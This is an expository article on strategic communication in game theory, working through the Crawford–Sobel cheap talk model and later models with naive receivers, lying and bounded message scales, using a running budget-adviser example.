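# Naive receivers in strategic communication: how bounded rationality changes the equilibrium of information transmission

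## What does the standard theory of cheap talk predict when every receiver is strategic?

Strategic communication is the branch of game theory that studies what an informed speaker tells a listener who must act on the information, when the two have somewhat different interests. For example, financial analysts recommend shares to investors, and departments report their needs to a finance ministry. In both cases the speaker has a reason to slant the information. A naive receiver is a listener who takes it at face value anyway. Economists long assumed that every listener fully allowed for the speaker's motives. Since about 2000, they have built models that drop this assumption for some listeners, which changes the predictions about what speakers say and who loses by it.

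The benchmark for all of these models is the cheap talk model in Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*. Cheap talk consists of messages that don't themselves affect the sender's payoff, commit no one to anything and can't be checked by the listener. It differs from costly signalling, where the message does affect the sender's payoff (a degree takes years of work), and from disclosure, where a speaker may keep quiet but can't say anything false. Thomas Schelling had already noted in 1960 that talk works differently between allies than between enemies. According to Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT course slides *Lecture 4*, thinking about the cases in between led to the 1982 paper.

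### The model

The sender learns the state, a number x, and sends a message m to one receiver. The receiver, who never sees x, then chooses an action y, also a number. The receiver wants the action to match the state and has the payoff −(y − x)². The sender wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed bias b, which both players know, and has the payoff −(y − x − b)². Both want higher actions in higher states and disagree only about the level. The talk is called cheap because m appears in neither payoff.

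As a running example, suppose an adviser knows the right budget for a project, while the decision maker knows only that it is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10 million. The adviser always wants the decision maker to spend 1 million more than the right amount. In millions, x is uniform on 0 to 10, and b = 1.

When losses are squared, a receiver who is unsure of the state does best by choosing the average of the states he thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. His expected loss is then the variance that remains in his beliefs.

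The solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In every state, the sender picks the message that is best for her, given how the receiver responds to each message. After every message, the receiver takes the action that is best for him, given what he then believes about the state. His beliefs follow by Bayes's rule from the prior probabilities and the sender's actual strategy, except after messages she never sends, where the rule does not apply. This exception causes little trouble in cheap talk, because the receiver can treat an unused message as if it were one she does use, and she then gains nothing by sending it.

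### Why the sender cannot reveal everything

Suppose the decision maker believes whatever the adviser reports. When the right budget is 4, an honest report leads to spending of 4, but the adviser would like 5, so she reports 5. The decision maker should therefore stop believing her.

Subtracting 1 from the sender's report doesn't help the receiver, because she would then add 2. The same problem arises whatever code they use. In any fully revealing equilibrium, each state would produce its own message, and the receiver would work out the state x and set y = x. But the sender in state 4 could then send the message for state 5 and get exactly the action she wants.

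In equilibrium, the sender can convey only coarse information about the state. Suppose that in some equilibrium the receiver takes two different actions, y₁ and a higher one y₂, depending on what he hears. Then there is a state c at which the sender is indifferent between y₁ and y₂. With squared losses, this is the state where her ideal action, c + b, is halfway between the two. She strictly prefers y₁ in every state below c and y₂ in every state above it.

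When the receiver hears a message that leads him to choose y₁, he can rule out all states above c. Since y₁ is an average of the remaining states, it cannot be greater than c. The midpoint of y₁ and y₂ is c + b, so y₂ must be at least c + 2b, and the two actions are at least 2b apart.

Only finitely many actions with gaps of that size fit on a line of finite length, and the states that lead to any one of them form an interval. In this equilibrium, called a partition equilibrium, the sender reveals only which interval the state lies in. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, uses the same argument for more general preferences, where the minimum gap between actions is the smallest distance between the two players' ideal points. The 1982 proof that such equilibria exist contained incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*,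 gave a counterexample to those statements and a correct proof, and the theorem still holds.

The widths of the intervals follow from the sender's indifference at each boundary. Take three neighbouring boundaries, c₀ < c₁ < c₂. With uniform states the receiver chooses the midpoint of whichever interval he hears about, so his two possible actions are (c₀ + c₁)/2 and (c₁ + c₂)/2. The sender at c₁ is indifferent if c₁ + b is the average of these. Multiplying out gives

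c₂ − c₁ = (c₁ − c₀) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b wider than the one below it, which keeps the sender from exaggerating. At a boundary, she is tempted to report the higher interval because she wants a higher action. If that interval is wide enough, reporting it leads the receiver to choose an action too high even for her. The 4b increment applies to the uniform case with a constant bias. Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, shows that when high states are more likely than low ones, the receiver chooses an action above the midpoint of each interval. This offsets part of the sender's bias, so the intervals can have similar widths.

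### The example worked through

With b = 1, each interval must be 4 wider than the last. Two intervals that fill the range from 0 to 10 must therefore have widths 3 and 7, which puts the cut at 3. The adviser reports "low" when the right budget is below 3 and "high" when it is above. The decision maker spends 1.5 after "low" and 6.5 after "high".

At the cut, where x = 3, the adviser would like spending of 4. The low action (1.5) and the high action (6.5) both miss that by 2.5, so she is indifferent, as required. In state 2.9 her ideal is 3.9, which is closer to 1.5, so she reports "low". In state 3.1 her ideal is 4.1, which is closer to 6.5, so she reports "high".

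Three intervals cannot work because their widths would be w, w + 4 and w + 8, which add up to more than 10 even if w is zero. In general, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 10.

A cut at 5 would make the reports most useful, but the adviser would not keep to it. If the decision maker expected a cut at 5 and responded with 2.5 and 7.5, the adviser would report "high" in every state above 4, because her ideal action in state 4 is 5, halfway between the two responses. A decision maker who anticipated this would respond with 2 and 7, and the adviser would move her cut to 3.5. The next round brings it to 3.25. Each adjustment is half the size of the previous one, and the cut converges to 3.

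With two intervals, the receiver's expected squared error is about 3.08. (The variance within an interval is its width squared over 12, and the state falls in the interval of width 3 with probability 0.3 and in the one of width 7 with probability 0.7.) With no communication, he would spend 5 whatever the state, and his expected squared error would be about 8.33. Learning only which interval contains the state therefore removes more than half of the loss, even though the adviser is biased.

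There is also an equilibrium without communication, which economists call babbling. The sender says the same thing in every state and the receiver ignores her, so she has no reason to say anything else. For b = 1, then, there are two equilibrium outcomes, and a prediction requires some reason to choose between them. Crawford and Sobel argued for the one with the most intervals because, under a regularity condition that the uniform case satisfies, both players prefer it before the sender learns the state. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) select the same outcome in a different way. They consider only strategies in which the sender uses higher messages in higher states and the receiver responds to higher messages with higher actions. They show that, under a similar condition, repeated mutual adjustment of the kind just traced for the cut converges on one informative outcome. The two-interval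 equilibrium is therefore the usual benchmark for the example.

The same calculation for other values of the bias gives the following.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Widths | Receiver's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.33, 3.33, 5.33 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 2 | 3, 7 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 9 | 6.08 |
| 2.5 or more | 1 (babbling) | 10 | 8.33 |

In *Cheap Talk*, an encyclopaedia entry on the field, Krishna and Morgan (2018) likewise give the general lesson that a more biased expert provides noisier information. There are exceptions outside the uniform case. Dilmé finds that reducing the conflict of interest in some states while leaving it unchanged in others can make communication worse.

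### What bias costs when nobody is naive

A strategic receiver is right on average. When the decision maker in the example hears "low", he spends 1.5, which is the average state in which he hears it. The same holds for "high" and 6.5. Across all states he spends 5 on average, which equals the average right budget. The adviser would like him to spend 6 on average, but nothing she says can change the average. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, this is why a finer partition also benefits the sender. Since she cannot shift the average action, communication can help her only by making spending follow the state more closely.

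The sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus b², or about 4.08 in the example. If she could commit to telling the whole truth, the receiver would lose nothing and she would lose only 1. The suspicion created by her bias therefore adds about 3.08 to her loss, more than the bias itself does.

The adviser could replace "low" and "high" with any two expressions, as long as both players know which interval each one stands for. Suppose she says "the right budget is 8" whenever it is below 3, and "the right budget is 2" whenever it is above 3. Both statements are false, but the decision maker knows the code and spends 1.5 after hearing "8" and 6.5 after hearing "2". Both players do exactly as well as before.

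Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses this freedom to relabel messages to distinguish lying from deception, which ordinary speech often blurs. He defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false in the state the sender has observed, whatever the receiver believes. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. Formally, the belief after the deceptive message is a mixture of the belief the other message would have produced and some belief that assigns the true state zero probability.

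Lying and deception can each occur without the other. A seller lies without deceiving anyone if every buyer correctly discounts the inflated claims, which Sobel notes people call puffery. A speaker can also deceive with true statements, by leaving things out. In the example, the adviser with the upside-down code lies almost all the time and deceives no one. She could just as well avoid lying by saying "the right budget is between 0 and 3" or "between 3 and 10". Sobel proves that every outcome in the Crawford–Sobel model can arise from an equilibrium in which the sender tells the truth, though only part of it, and also from an equilibrium without deception.

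A receiver who is right on average can still do badly in a particular state. Suppose the right budget is 3.5. The adviser reports "high" and the receiver spends 6.5, an error of 3. Had she reported "low", he would have spent 1.5, an error of 2. The "high" report is the worse one for him whenever the state lies between 3 and 4, which happens one time in ten. Sobel calls such a message damaging. It is not deceptive by his definition, because the report "low" would have led the receiver to rule out the true state. The receiver knows that this will sometimes happen, but he can avoid it only by ignoring the adviser, which would leave him worse off. Sobel allows that some equilibria of the model do contain deception in his sense, if the receiver reads an unused message in a way that would have brought him nearer the truth. He also discusses, but does not adopt, a stricter usage in which beliefs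 count as false only when they conflict with the adviser's actual strategy. On that usage, an equilibrium with strategic receivers contains no deception. Under either definition, bias does harm in the model by reducing the information conveyed, which hurts the adviser as well as the receiver.

### When interests are opposed

As the table shows, communication in the example stops once the bias reaches 2.5, although the two players still agree that higher states call for higher actions. It stops for a simpler reason when their interests conflict completely, so that whatever one player gains the other loses. If the message carried information that the receiver could use to raise his own payoff, using it would lower the sender's, and she would do better to make the message uninformative. So in every equilibrium the receiver gains nothing from listening, and both players' expected payoffs are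 the same as they would be without communication.

Cheap talk can also fail when the sender wants the same thing in every state. A job applicant who always prefers the highest possible wage will say whatever produces it, regardless of ability, so an employer who knows this learns nothing from an unsupported claim of talent. In a setting like this one, cheap talk can be informative only if the action the sender wants depends on the state.

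### Inflated language and fooled listeners

Real communication between people with different interests does not look much like this. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against Henry Blodget, an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch during the internet-share bubble. The bank's analysts graded shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). Between 1999 and 2001, Blodget gave no internet share a 4 or a 5. He publicly kept LifeMinders at 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run while its share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, but he described the share with contempt in an e-mail to fellow analysts.

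The standard theory is consistent with the inflated scale but doesn't explain it. If every investor had known that a 2 from Merrill Lynch could mean "worthless", the grades would have misled nobody, and nobody would have lost money by them. But if words are arbitrary, a sender with an upward bias might as well understate as overstate. Crawford observes that senders instead tend to lie in the direction that would help them if the listener believed every word. He adds that equilibrium cannot account for systematic deception, which is common and succeeds even between outright enemies. In experiments, too, senders are more truthful and receivers more trusting than any equilibrium allows.

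The obvious repair is to suppose that some receivers believe every word. So far the receiver has been strategic, or sophisticated, meaning that he knows the sender's equilibrium strategy and uses it to infer what he can about the state from the message. A naive, or credulous, receiver takes the literal meaning of the message as true and acts on it. In Sobel's formal version, he updates his beliefs as if the literal content of the message were an established fact and the only thing he had learned. If he hears "the right budget is 7", he is certain that it is 7 and spends 7. A lie therefore always makes him rule out the true state. The naive share, α, is the fraction of receivers who are naive or, if there is only one receiver, the probability that he is naive.

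Even a few naive receivers give the sender a reason to care about the literal meaning of her words. Suppose the adviser uses the upside-down code again, the state is 2, and she wants spending of 3. She says "the right budget is 8". A strategic decision maker who knows the code spends 1.5, as before, but a naive one spends 8, which is 5 million more than even the adviser wants. If she were sure the decision maker was naive, she would say "3", overstating the state by exactly her bias.

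## How does the sender's message change when some receivers believe it?

When the adviser cannot tell which kind of receiver she faces, or addresses both kinds at once, she overstates by more than her bias. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) calculated the size of this overstatement in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*. They kept the sender, the known bias and the payoffs of the Crawford–Sobel model but removed the upper limit on the state, so the right budget in the running example can be arbitrarily large.

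### Why words become costly

A naive receiver takes the adviser's message literally and acts on it, so the message affects the adviser's payoff directly, whatever strategic receivers infer from it. This turns cheap talk into costly signalling. Even without a fine, exaggerating can lower the adviser's payoff, because naive receivers may spend more than even she wants.

Naive receivers make full revelation possible. When all receivers are strategic, full revelation fails because the sender gains by switching to the message for a higher state. When some are naive, the same switch also leads the naive receivers to spend more. If they already spend more than the sender would like, she has a reason not to switch.

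### Deriving the message

Suppose the adviser sends one report to many offices, each of which must fund its own copy of the project. A share α of the offices is naive. The adviser cares only about average spending, which she wants to equal x + b. A financial analyst who publishes a forecast and cares about the market's overall response is in a similar position.

The aim is to find an equilibrium in which each state has its own message and higher states have higher messages. On hearing m, strategic receivers work out the state that produces it, written x̂(m), and spend that amount. Naive receivers spend m. In state x, the sender therefore chooses m to maximise

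−[(1 − α)x̂(m) + αm − x − b]².

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the first-order condition

−2[(1 − α)x̂(m) + αm − x − b] × [(1 − α)x̂′(m) + α] = 0.

Here x̂′(m) is the rate at which strategic receivers raise their spending as the message rises. It is positive if higher states have higher messages, so the second bracket is positive and the first must be zero. In equilibrium strategic receivers infer the state correctly, so x̂(m) = x. This leaves

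(1 − α)x + αm = x + b, or m = x + b/α.

The sender's payoff can never exceed zero, and this message gives her zero in every state, so she cannot do better with any other.

With α = 1/4 and b = 1, the adviser's message is x + 4. If the right budget x is 6, she says "10". Strategic offices know that she adds 4, so they spend 6, while naive offices spend 10. Average spending is three quarters of 6 plus one quarter of 10, which is the 7 she wants. For any x, the strategic offices learn the truth and spend x, and the naive offices spend x + 4. This overspending by a quarter of the audience raises the average to x + 1 and accounts for the adviser's entire bias.

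The size of the overstatement can also be found by tracing how the adviser and the strategic offices respond to each other. She exaggerates, they discount her message, and she exaggerates more. This escalation never ends when every office is strategic, but when some are naive, each increase is smaller than the last. If every office believed the adviser, she would overstate by 1. If the strategic offices learn this and subtract 1, average spending falls by only 0.75, because the naive quarter does not adjust, so she raises her overstatement to 1.75. The strategic offices then subtract 1.75, and she goes to about 2.31, then 2.73, approaching 4. In general, if strategic receivers subtract i, she overstates by b + (1 − α)i. The overstatement equals the correction only when both are b/α, and they are never equal when α is zero.

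### One receiver who may be naive

Now suppose that there is a single decision maker, naive with probability α. The adviser no longer gets an average of the two actions. She gets one or the other, and her expected payoff is

−(1 − α)(x̂(m) − x − b)² − α(m − x − b)².

After division by −2, the first-order condition is

(1 − α)(x̂(m) − x − b)x̂′(m) + α(m − x − b) = 0.

Again x̂(m) = x in equilibrium. If the sender overstates by the same amount in every state, a message that is higher by 1 makes a strategic receiver infer a state that is higher by 1, so x̂′(m) = 1. The condition becomes

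α(m − x − b) = (1 − α)b,

and the solution is again m = x + b/α.

The two sides of this equation show why the sender stops where she does. In state 6, with α = 1/4, she wants spending of 7 and says "10". A strategic receiver spends 6, which is 1 too little for her, and a naive receiver spends 10, which is 3 too much. A slightly higher message would raise spending in both cases, which helps her if the receiver is strategic and hurts her if he is naive. With squared losses, the marginal gain or loss is proportional to the distance from her ideal. The strategic case is three times as likely, but the naive action is three times as far from her ideal, so the two effects cancel. She would gain by raising a message of "9" or lowering one of "11".

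Although the message is the same as before, the sender is worse off. Her expected loss is

(1 − α)b² + α(b/α − b)² = b²(1/α − 1),

which is 3 in the example. With the pool of offices it was zero, whatever the naive share. The expected action equals her ideal in both cases, but with one receiver she also bears the risk of getting 6 or 10 instead of 7. Her expected loss is exactly the variance of the receiver's action.

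The way the sender's payoff combines the listeners' actions matters more here than the number of listeners. If an adviser with thousands of clients suffers a separate loss from each client's error, her average loss is the same as if she faced a single uncertain receiver. She gets her ideal outcome without loss only if one client's overspending can offset another's underspending.

The result for the pool also assumes that strategic receivers care about the state of the world and not about what other receivers do. *Propaganda and credulity* (Little, 2017) drops this assumption. In its model, citizens want to support the government if it performs well and if other citizens support it. Some citizens don't know that propaganda inflates the government's record. The others know, but they still respond to the propaganda because they want to do what the credulous citizens do. When this motive is strong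 enough, they behave exactly as the credulous do. The same could happen among investors who buy because they expect others to buy, and strategic spending would no longer stay at x.

### What the three theorems establish

The formula x + b/α applies to squared losses. For more general preferences, Kartik and his co-authors prove three theorems. Each compares the equilibrium message with the complete-information message, which the sender would choose if strategic receivers already knew the state and she could influence only the naive ones. With squared losses, the complete-information message is x + b/α for a pool of receivers and x + b for a single receiver.

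Theorem 1 shows that, with the pool of receivers, there is exactly one separating equilibrium in which the message is differentiable and non-decreasing in the state. In this equilibrium, the sender uses her complete-information message in every state, so she always gets her ideal outcome. The theorem holds whether or not there is a lowest state, and even if receivers are only partly naive. One sufficient condition on preferences is that the sender's ideal action responds at least as strongly to the state as the receivers' ideal action does.

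Theorem 2 covers both a single receiver who may be naive and a sender who finds lying costly, when the state has a lower bound. House prices, for example, cannot fall below zero but have no obvious upper limit. In the lowest state, strategic receivers cannot believe the state is lower than it is, so the sender has no reason to exaggerate beyond her complete-information message. The Riley condition requires that she does not. Under this condition, Theorem 2 establishes that there is exactly one differentiable separating equilibrium. The message rises with the state and exceeds the complete-information message in every state except the lowest.

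With squared losses, let v = m − x be the overstatement. The first-order condition then becomes

v′(x) = (b/α − v)/(v − b).

The overstatement starts at b in the lowest state and climbs towards b/α without reaching it. If b = 1, α = 1/4 and the lowest possible budget is zero, the adviser says "1" when the right budget is 0. At 1.3 she says "4.3", an overstatement of 3, and at 7.3 she says "11.2", an overstatement of 3.9. For a single receiver, x + 4 is therefore a good approximation of her message only when the right budget, x, is well above zero.

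The Riley condition matters because signalling games usually have many separating equilibria. *Linear Riley equilibria in quadratic signaling games* (Weng, Wu and Yin, 2023) defines a Riley equilibrium as the separating equilibrium that gives the sender her highest payoff in every state. In the example with a lower bound, the adviser's expected loss in state 0 is 0.75, compared with 3 if she overstated by 4 from the start. That constant overstatement is also possible in equilibrium because, as Kartik and colleagues note, an increasing separating equilibrium can start from any higher message. But it requires a strategic receiver who would spend at least 3 on hearing "1", since otherwise the adviser in state 0 would say "1" instead of "4". He would have to take a surprisingly low claim as a sign of a fairly high budget.

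Theorem 3 covers a single receiver when the state is unbounded in both directions, as with an expert's report on where a terrorist group stands ideologically. Because there is no lowest state at which to fix the message, the theorem requires narrower preferences, in which losses depend only on the distance between an action and the sender's ideal. It establishes that an increasing separating equilibrium exists, but not that it is unique. With squared losses, x + b/α is such an equilibrium. The first-order condition also has other increasing solutions, in which the sender overstates by more than b/α in every state, and by the most in low states. She is worse off under all of them than under x + b/α.

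### What uniqueness leaves out

The uniqueness claims in the first two theorems apply to the sender's strategy within a particular class of equilibria. Theorem 1 excludes messages that fall as the state rises. Suppose that states have no limit in either direction, a quarter of receivers are naive, and the sender in state x says "40 − 3x". Strategic receivers can still work out x. But average spending is three quarters of x plus one quarter of 40 − 3x, which is 10 in every state. Since no message can change the average, the sender has no reason to deviate, and this too is a fully revealing equilibrium. Kartik and his co-authors set decreasing strategies aside as implausible because senders in higher states typically prefer higher messages.

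More seriously, the theorems do not cover equilibria that reveal only part of the information. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, show that every partition outcome of the fully strategic game survives if the naive share is small enough. In the example with budgets between 0 and 10, the adviser would say "1.5" when the right budget is below 3 and "6.5" when it is above 3. A strategic decision maker responds to these messages by spending exactly the amounts stated, so a naive one spends the same, and his spending is right on average.

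To deter the adviser from saying "2" instead of "1.5", a strategic receiver would have to respond by spending slightly less than 1.5, so that expected spending stayed at 1.5. The adviser would then be exchanging a certain outcome for a gamble with the same average, which she dislikes. This requires strategic receivers to take an unexpectedly high claim as evidence of a lower state, and an unexpectedly low one as evidence of a higher state. Ottaviani and Squintani call such beliefs somewhat implausible. The equilibrium with m = x + b/α does not need them when states are unlimited in both directions, because every possible message is then in use. The 2007 paper suggests that a standard restriction on beliefs after unexpected messages would leave only the separating equilibria, but it does not prove this.

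The restriction to differentiable strategies probably matters less. Mailath (1987), in *Incentive Compatibility in Signaling Games with a Continuum of Types*, proved that when the possible states form an interval and one of two further conditions holds, a strategy must be differentiable if no sender gains by imitating another. One of these conditions fixes the sender's strategy at an initial point, much as the Riley condition does. Theorem 2 extends his analysis to states without an upper limit, though under somewhat different assumptions.

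### As naive receivers become rare

Strangely, the formula implies that the sender exaggerates more when fewer receivers are naive (smaller α). The table shows this for b = 1, with states unlimited in both directions.

| Naive share α | Message | Naive receiver's squared error | Sender's loss, pool | Sender's expected loss, single receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | x + 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
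| 1/4 | x + 4 | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| 1/10 | x + 10 | 100 | 0 | 9 |
| 1/100 | x + 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 99 |

When one office in a hundred is naive, the adviser reports a right budget of 6 million as 106 million, because that office has to overspend by 100 million to raise the average by 1 million. As the naive share shrinks, the harm to each naive receiver grows without limit, but the adviser loses nothing when there is a pool of receivers. With a single receiver, the adviser's expected loss also grows without limit as the chance that the receiver is naive shrinks.

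In the model, one naive receiver in a million is enough for full revelation, but the fully revealing equilibrium disappears when all receivers are strategic (α = 0). Kartik and his co-authors point out that every equilibrium is then a partition equilibrium again, even if the state is unbounded, as long as the two players' ideal actions always differ by at least some fixed amount.

A sender facing a single receiver probably would not go along with this. Suppose she could stay silent, and a receiver of either kind would then spend the average of all possible budgets. If the variance of the right budget were 8.33, as in the original example, her loss from silence would be 9.33 (the variance plus b²). Her loss in the fully revealing equilibrium is larger than that once α falls below about 0.097. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, find a similar problem in a model where lying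 is costly. As the cost of lying shrinks towards zero, communication becomes fully revealing, but the sender's bias and her costs grow without limit. They expect that in practice she would refuse to communicate if she could. In *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026), the sender bears a cost for departing from a private standard, such as an analyst's own valuation model. Any positive cost, however small, allows an equilibrium close to full revelation, which is impossible when the cost is zero, but the sender can end up worse off than with no communication at all.

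### What the sender and the receivers must know

Kartik and his co-authors observe that, for a single receiver, α can be the probability that the sender assigns to his being naive, even if she is wrong. Suppose the decision maker is certainly strategic, but the adviser thinks there is a one-in-four chance that he is naive. She says x + 4. If he knows what she thinks, he subtracts 4 and spends the right amount. She expected a loss of 3 but suffers a loss of 1. Her recommendation is as inflated as before but deceives nobody, so inflated recommendations do not prove that anyone believes them.

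The strategic receiver needs to know both the sender's bias and the chance of naivety she assumes. If she thought that chance was one half, she would overstate by only 2, and a receiver who subtracted 4 would spend 2 million too little. Kartik and his co-authors contrast their result with John Morgan and Phillip Stocken's 2003 model of stock recommendations, in which all receivers are strategic but don't know whether the sender is biased. That model has no fully revealing equilibrium, even with an unlimited state.

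### How much depends on having no upper limit

The most demanding assumption is that the sender can always make a higher claim. Suppose everyone knows the right budget is at most 10. With α = 1/4, the adviser in state 8 would need to say "12". Kartik (2008) studies the case with an upper limit in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, and says that the 2007 result "relies essentially" on there being no limit. The 2007 paper defends the assumption for share price forecasts and assessments of students' ability, but accepts that a limit is natural in other cases, such as advice on dividing a fixed sum between the army and the air force.

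Strictly, the sender needs naive receivers to believe any number she names. Ottaviani and Squintani note that if a naive receiver would act on "12" even though the budget cannot exceed 10, a fully revealing equilibrium would exist despite the limit. If even naive receivers reject impossible claims, the sender runs out of room to exaggerate in high states and has to group some of them together. With b and α fixed, this group becomes a negligible share of the range of states as the range grows. But the sender needs more room when fewer receivers are naive. The adviser has to exaggerate by 4 million when a quarter of receivers are naive, and by 100 million when one in a hundred is.

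## What happens when there is a highest claim the sender can make?

Many scales have a highest point, such as "strong buy" for a share rating, an A for a school mark, or all the money the ministry has to spend for a budget request. Ottaviani and Squintani construct an equilibrium for such scales in which the sender exaggerates in low states but still reveals them exactly, and makes the same top claim, or nearly the same one, in all high states.

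The setting is again the original one, with states spread evenly from 0 to an upper limit U and a single receiver who is naive with probability α. Messages and actions also range from 0 to U, and a naive receiver would respond to a claim above U by spending U. In the running example, U = 10 and b = 1, and from here on half of receivers are naive (α = 1/2). Without a limit, the adviser would say x + 2 in state x. In state 9 that would be "11", but a naive receiver would spend 10, the same as after hearing "10".

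Near the top of the range, overspending by naive receivers no longer deters the adviser from exaggerating further. In state 9.5 she wants spending of 10.5, and no claim can make anyone spend more than that, so nothing stops her from making the claim she would make in a higher state. Kartik proves more generally that if the state is bounded and the sender never makes a lower claim in a higher state, no equilibrium reveals every state, whatever the share of naive receivers.

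### Where the bunching starts

Let a₀ be the state at which the adviser stops revealing. When the state x is below a₀, she says x + b/α, and strategic receivers subtract b/α and spend x. Suppose for now that she always says "U" when the state is above a₀. A strategic receiver who hears "U" knows only that the state lies between a₀ and U, so he spends the midpoint, (a₀ + U)/2, while a naive receiver spends U.

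At a₀ itself the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages. Revealing the state costs her b²(1/α − 1), as in the model without a limit. If she says "U" instead, naive spending differs from her ideal, a₀ + b, by U − a₀ − b, and strategic spending differs from it by (U − a₀)/2 − b. The cut therefore satisfies

α(U − a₀ − b)² + (1 − α)((U − a₀)/2 − b)² = b²(1/α − 1).

Only the length of the bunched range, U − a₀, matters in this equation. Measuring that length in units of the bias, with K = (U − a₀)/b, and dividing by b² gives

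α(K − 1)² + (1 − α)(K/2 − 1)² = 1/α − 1.

Both b and U have dropped out, so K depends on α alone, and the cut is

a₀ = U − bK(α).

The equation is quadratic in K. The larger root is the correct one, because the smaller root would put the cut so high that x + b/α would exceed U before x reached the cut.

With α = 1/2, the equation reduces to 0.625K² = 1.5K. Its nonzero root is K = 2.4, which puts the cut at 7.6. When the right budget is below 7.6, the adviser overstates it by 2, and strategic receivers subtract the 2. When it is above 7.6, she says "10", and strategic receivers spend 8.8.

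In state 7.6 the adviser wants spending of 8.6. If she says "9.6", a strategic receiver spends 7.6 and a naive one spends 9.6. Each misses her ideal by 1, so her expected loss is 1. If she says "10", a strategic receiver spends 8.8 and a naive one spends 10. The errors are 0.2 and 1.4, and their squares, 0.04 and 1.96, again average 1. In state 7.5 her expected loss from saying "10" would be 1.17, so she instead makes a claim that reveals the state to a strategic receiver. In state 7.7 the loss from saying "10" is 0.85, so she says "10".

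The bunching thus begins before the adviser runs out of numbers. In state 7.8 she could still say "9.8", but "10" makes strategic receivers spend 8.8, which is exactly what she wants. She gains more from this than she loses from the extra overspending by naive receivers.

Strategic receivers learn much more than they would if nobody were naive. They err only in the top 24 per cent of states, and their expected squared error is about 0.12, compared with 3.08 in the two-interval equilibrium of the fully strategic model. Naive receivers overspend by 2 in every state below the cut. They overspend by 2.4 just above it, and by less as the state approaches 10. Their overspending averages 1.81 over all states.

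### When one top message is not enough

If fewer receivers are naive, a single top message may not work. Suppose α = 1/5, so that the adviser overstates by 5 in low states. With one top message, the indifference condition gives K = 4.62, which puts the cut 4.62 below the limit U. To reveal a state just below the cut, the adviser would have to overstate it by 5, and her claim would be above U.

Ottaviani and Squintani solve this by giving the sender several distinct top messages, all close to U. A naive receiver responds to any of them by spending about U, so the sender's choice among them matters only because of what strategic receivers infer from it. That choice is therefore cheap talk, and the Crawford–Sobel rule applies again, making each interval in the top range 4b wider than the one below it.

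The number of top intervals, N(α), is the largest N for which α is less than 1/(2N(N − 1)). There is one when α exceeds 1/4, two when α is between 1/12 and 1/4, and three when it is between 1/24 and 1/12. Ottaviani and Squintani call it surprising that the number depends only on α. In the fully strategic model, N intervals fit into a range only if it is longer than 2bN(N − 1). Here the range has length b/α, the room the sender needs for her overstatement, so b cancels from the condition. For example, only one interval fits if she overstates by less than 4b, but two fit if she overstates by 5b.

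With α = 1/5, b = 1 and a limit of 100, K is 5.26. The adviser says x + 5 in every state x below 94.74. Between 94.74 and 95.37 she sends one message close to 100, and above 95.37 she sends another. Strategic receivers respond to these two messages with about 95.06 and 97.69.

These cut points are approximate because the two top messages cannot both be exactly "100". A naive receiver spends slightly less after "99.9" than after "100", which slightly shifts the adviser's indifference point. The cut at 7.6 is exact because there is only one top interval in that case.

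Kartik's model avoids the approximation by allowing many phrasings of the same claim. "The right budget is 100" and "you should believe that the right budget is 100" have the same literal meaning, so naive receivers treat them alike, but strategic receivers can associate each phrasing with a different interval. Claims above the limit could serve the same purpose, since a naive receiver would spend 100 after either "101" or "102".

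### How much the sender reveals

The revealed share of the range is

a₀/U = 1 − (b/U)K(α).

Ottaviani and Squintani show that K falls as α rises, so the sender reveals more states when more receivers are naive. The table gives the cut for U = 10 and b = 1.

| Naive share α | Overstatement in low states | K | Sender reveals states below | Strategic response to "10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | – |
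| 3/4 | 1.33 | 1.66 | 8.34 | 9.17 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3.28 | 6.72 | 8.36 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

In the first row every receiver is naive. The adviser gets the spending she wants up to state 9, and above that she gets 10. The outcome is the same as if the decision maker had let her set the budget herself, up to a ceiling of 10. Further down the table, she has to overstate more to reveal a state, so she reaches the ceiling at a lower state. In this example the range of revealed states disappears just before the naive share falls to one in ten, because even in state 0 she would have to claim nearly the whole budget. Ottaviani and Squintani infer that teaching naive receivers about biased advice can make that advice less informative.

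A larger bias also shrinks the revealed range. With α = 1/2, each additional 1 million of bias lowers the cut by 2.4 million, so the cut is at 8.8 when b = 0.5 and at 5.2 when b = 2.

Raising the upper limit has the opposite effect, because the bunched range has length bK whatever U is. With b = 1 and α = 1/2, that length is 2.4, which is 24 per cent of the states when the limit is 10, 2.4 per cent when it is 100 and 0.24 per cent when it is 1,000. As U grows without bound, the share of states revealed approaches one and the equilibrium approaches the fully revealing one that Kartik and colleagues found for unlimited states. Their assumption of no upper limit is therefore a reasonable simplification when the range is many times longer than b/α. That may well be true of share prices, but a five-point rating scale leaves the sender very little room to exaggerate.

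### Claims that nobody makes

In the example with α = 1/2, the adviser never makes a claim below "2", because she says "2" even when the right budget is zero. She also never makes a claim between "9.6" and "10". The equilibrium still has to specify how a strategic receiver would respond to such claims, since his response determines whether she is tempted to make them. Ottaviani and Squintani choose extreme beliefs to make the equilibrium as easy as possible to sustain. The strategic receiver is certain that the state is 10 after a claim below "2", and that it is 0 after a claim between "9.6" and "10".

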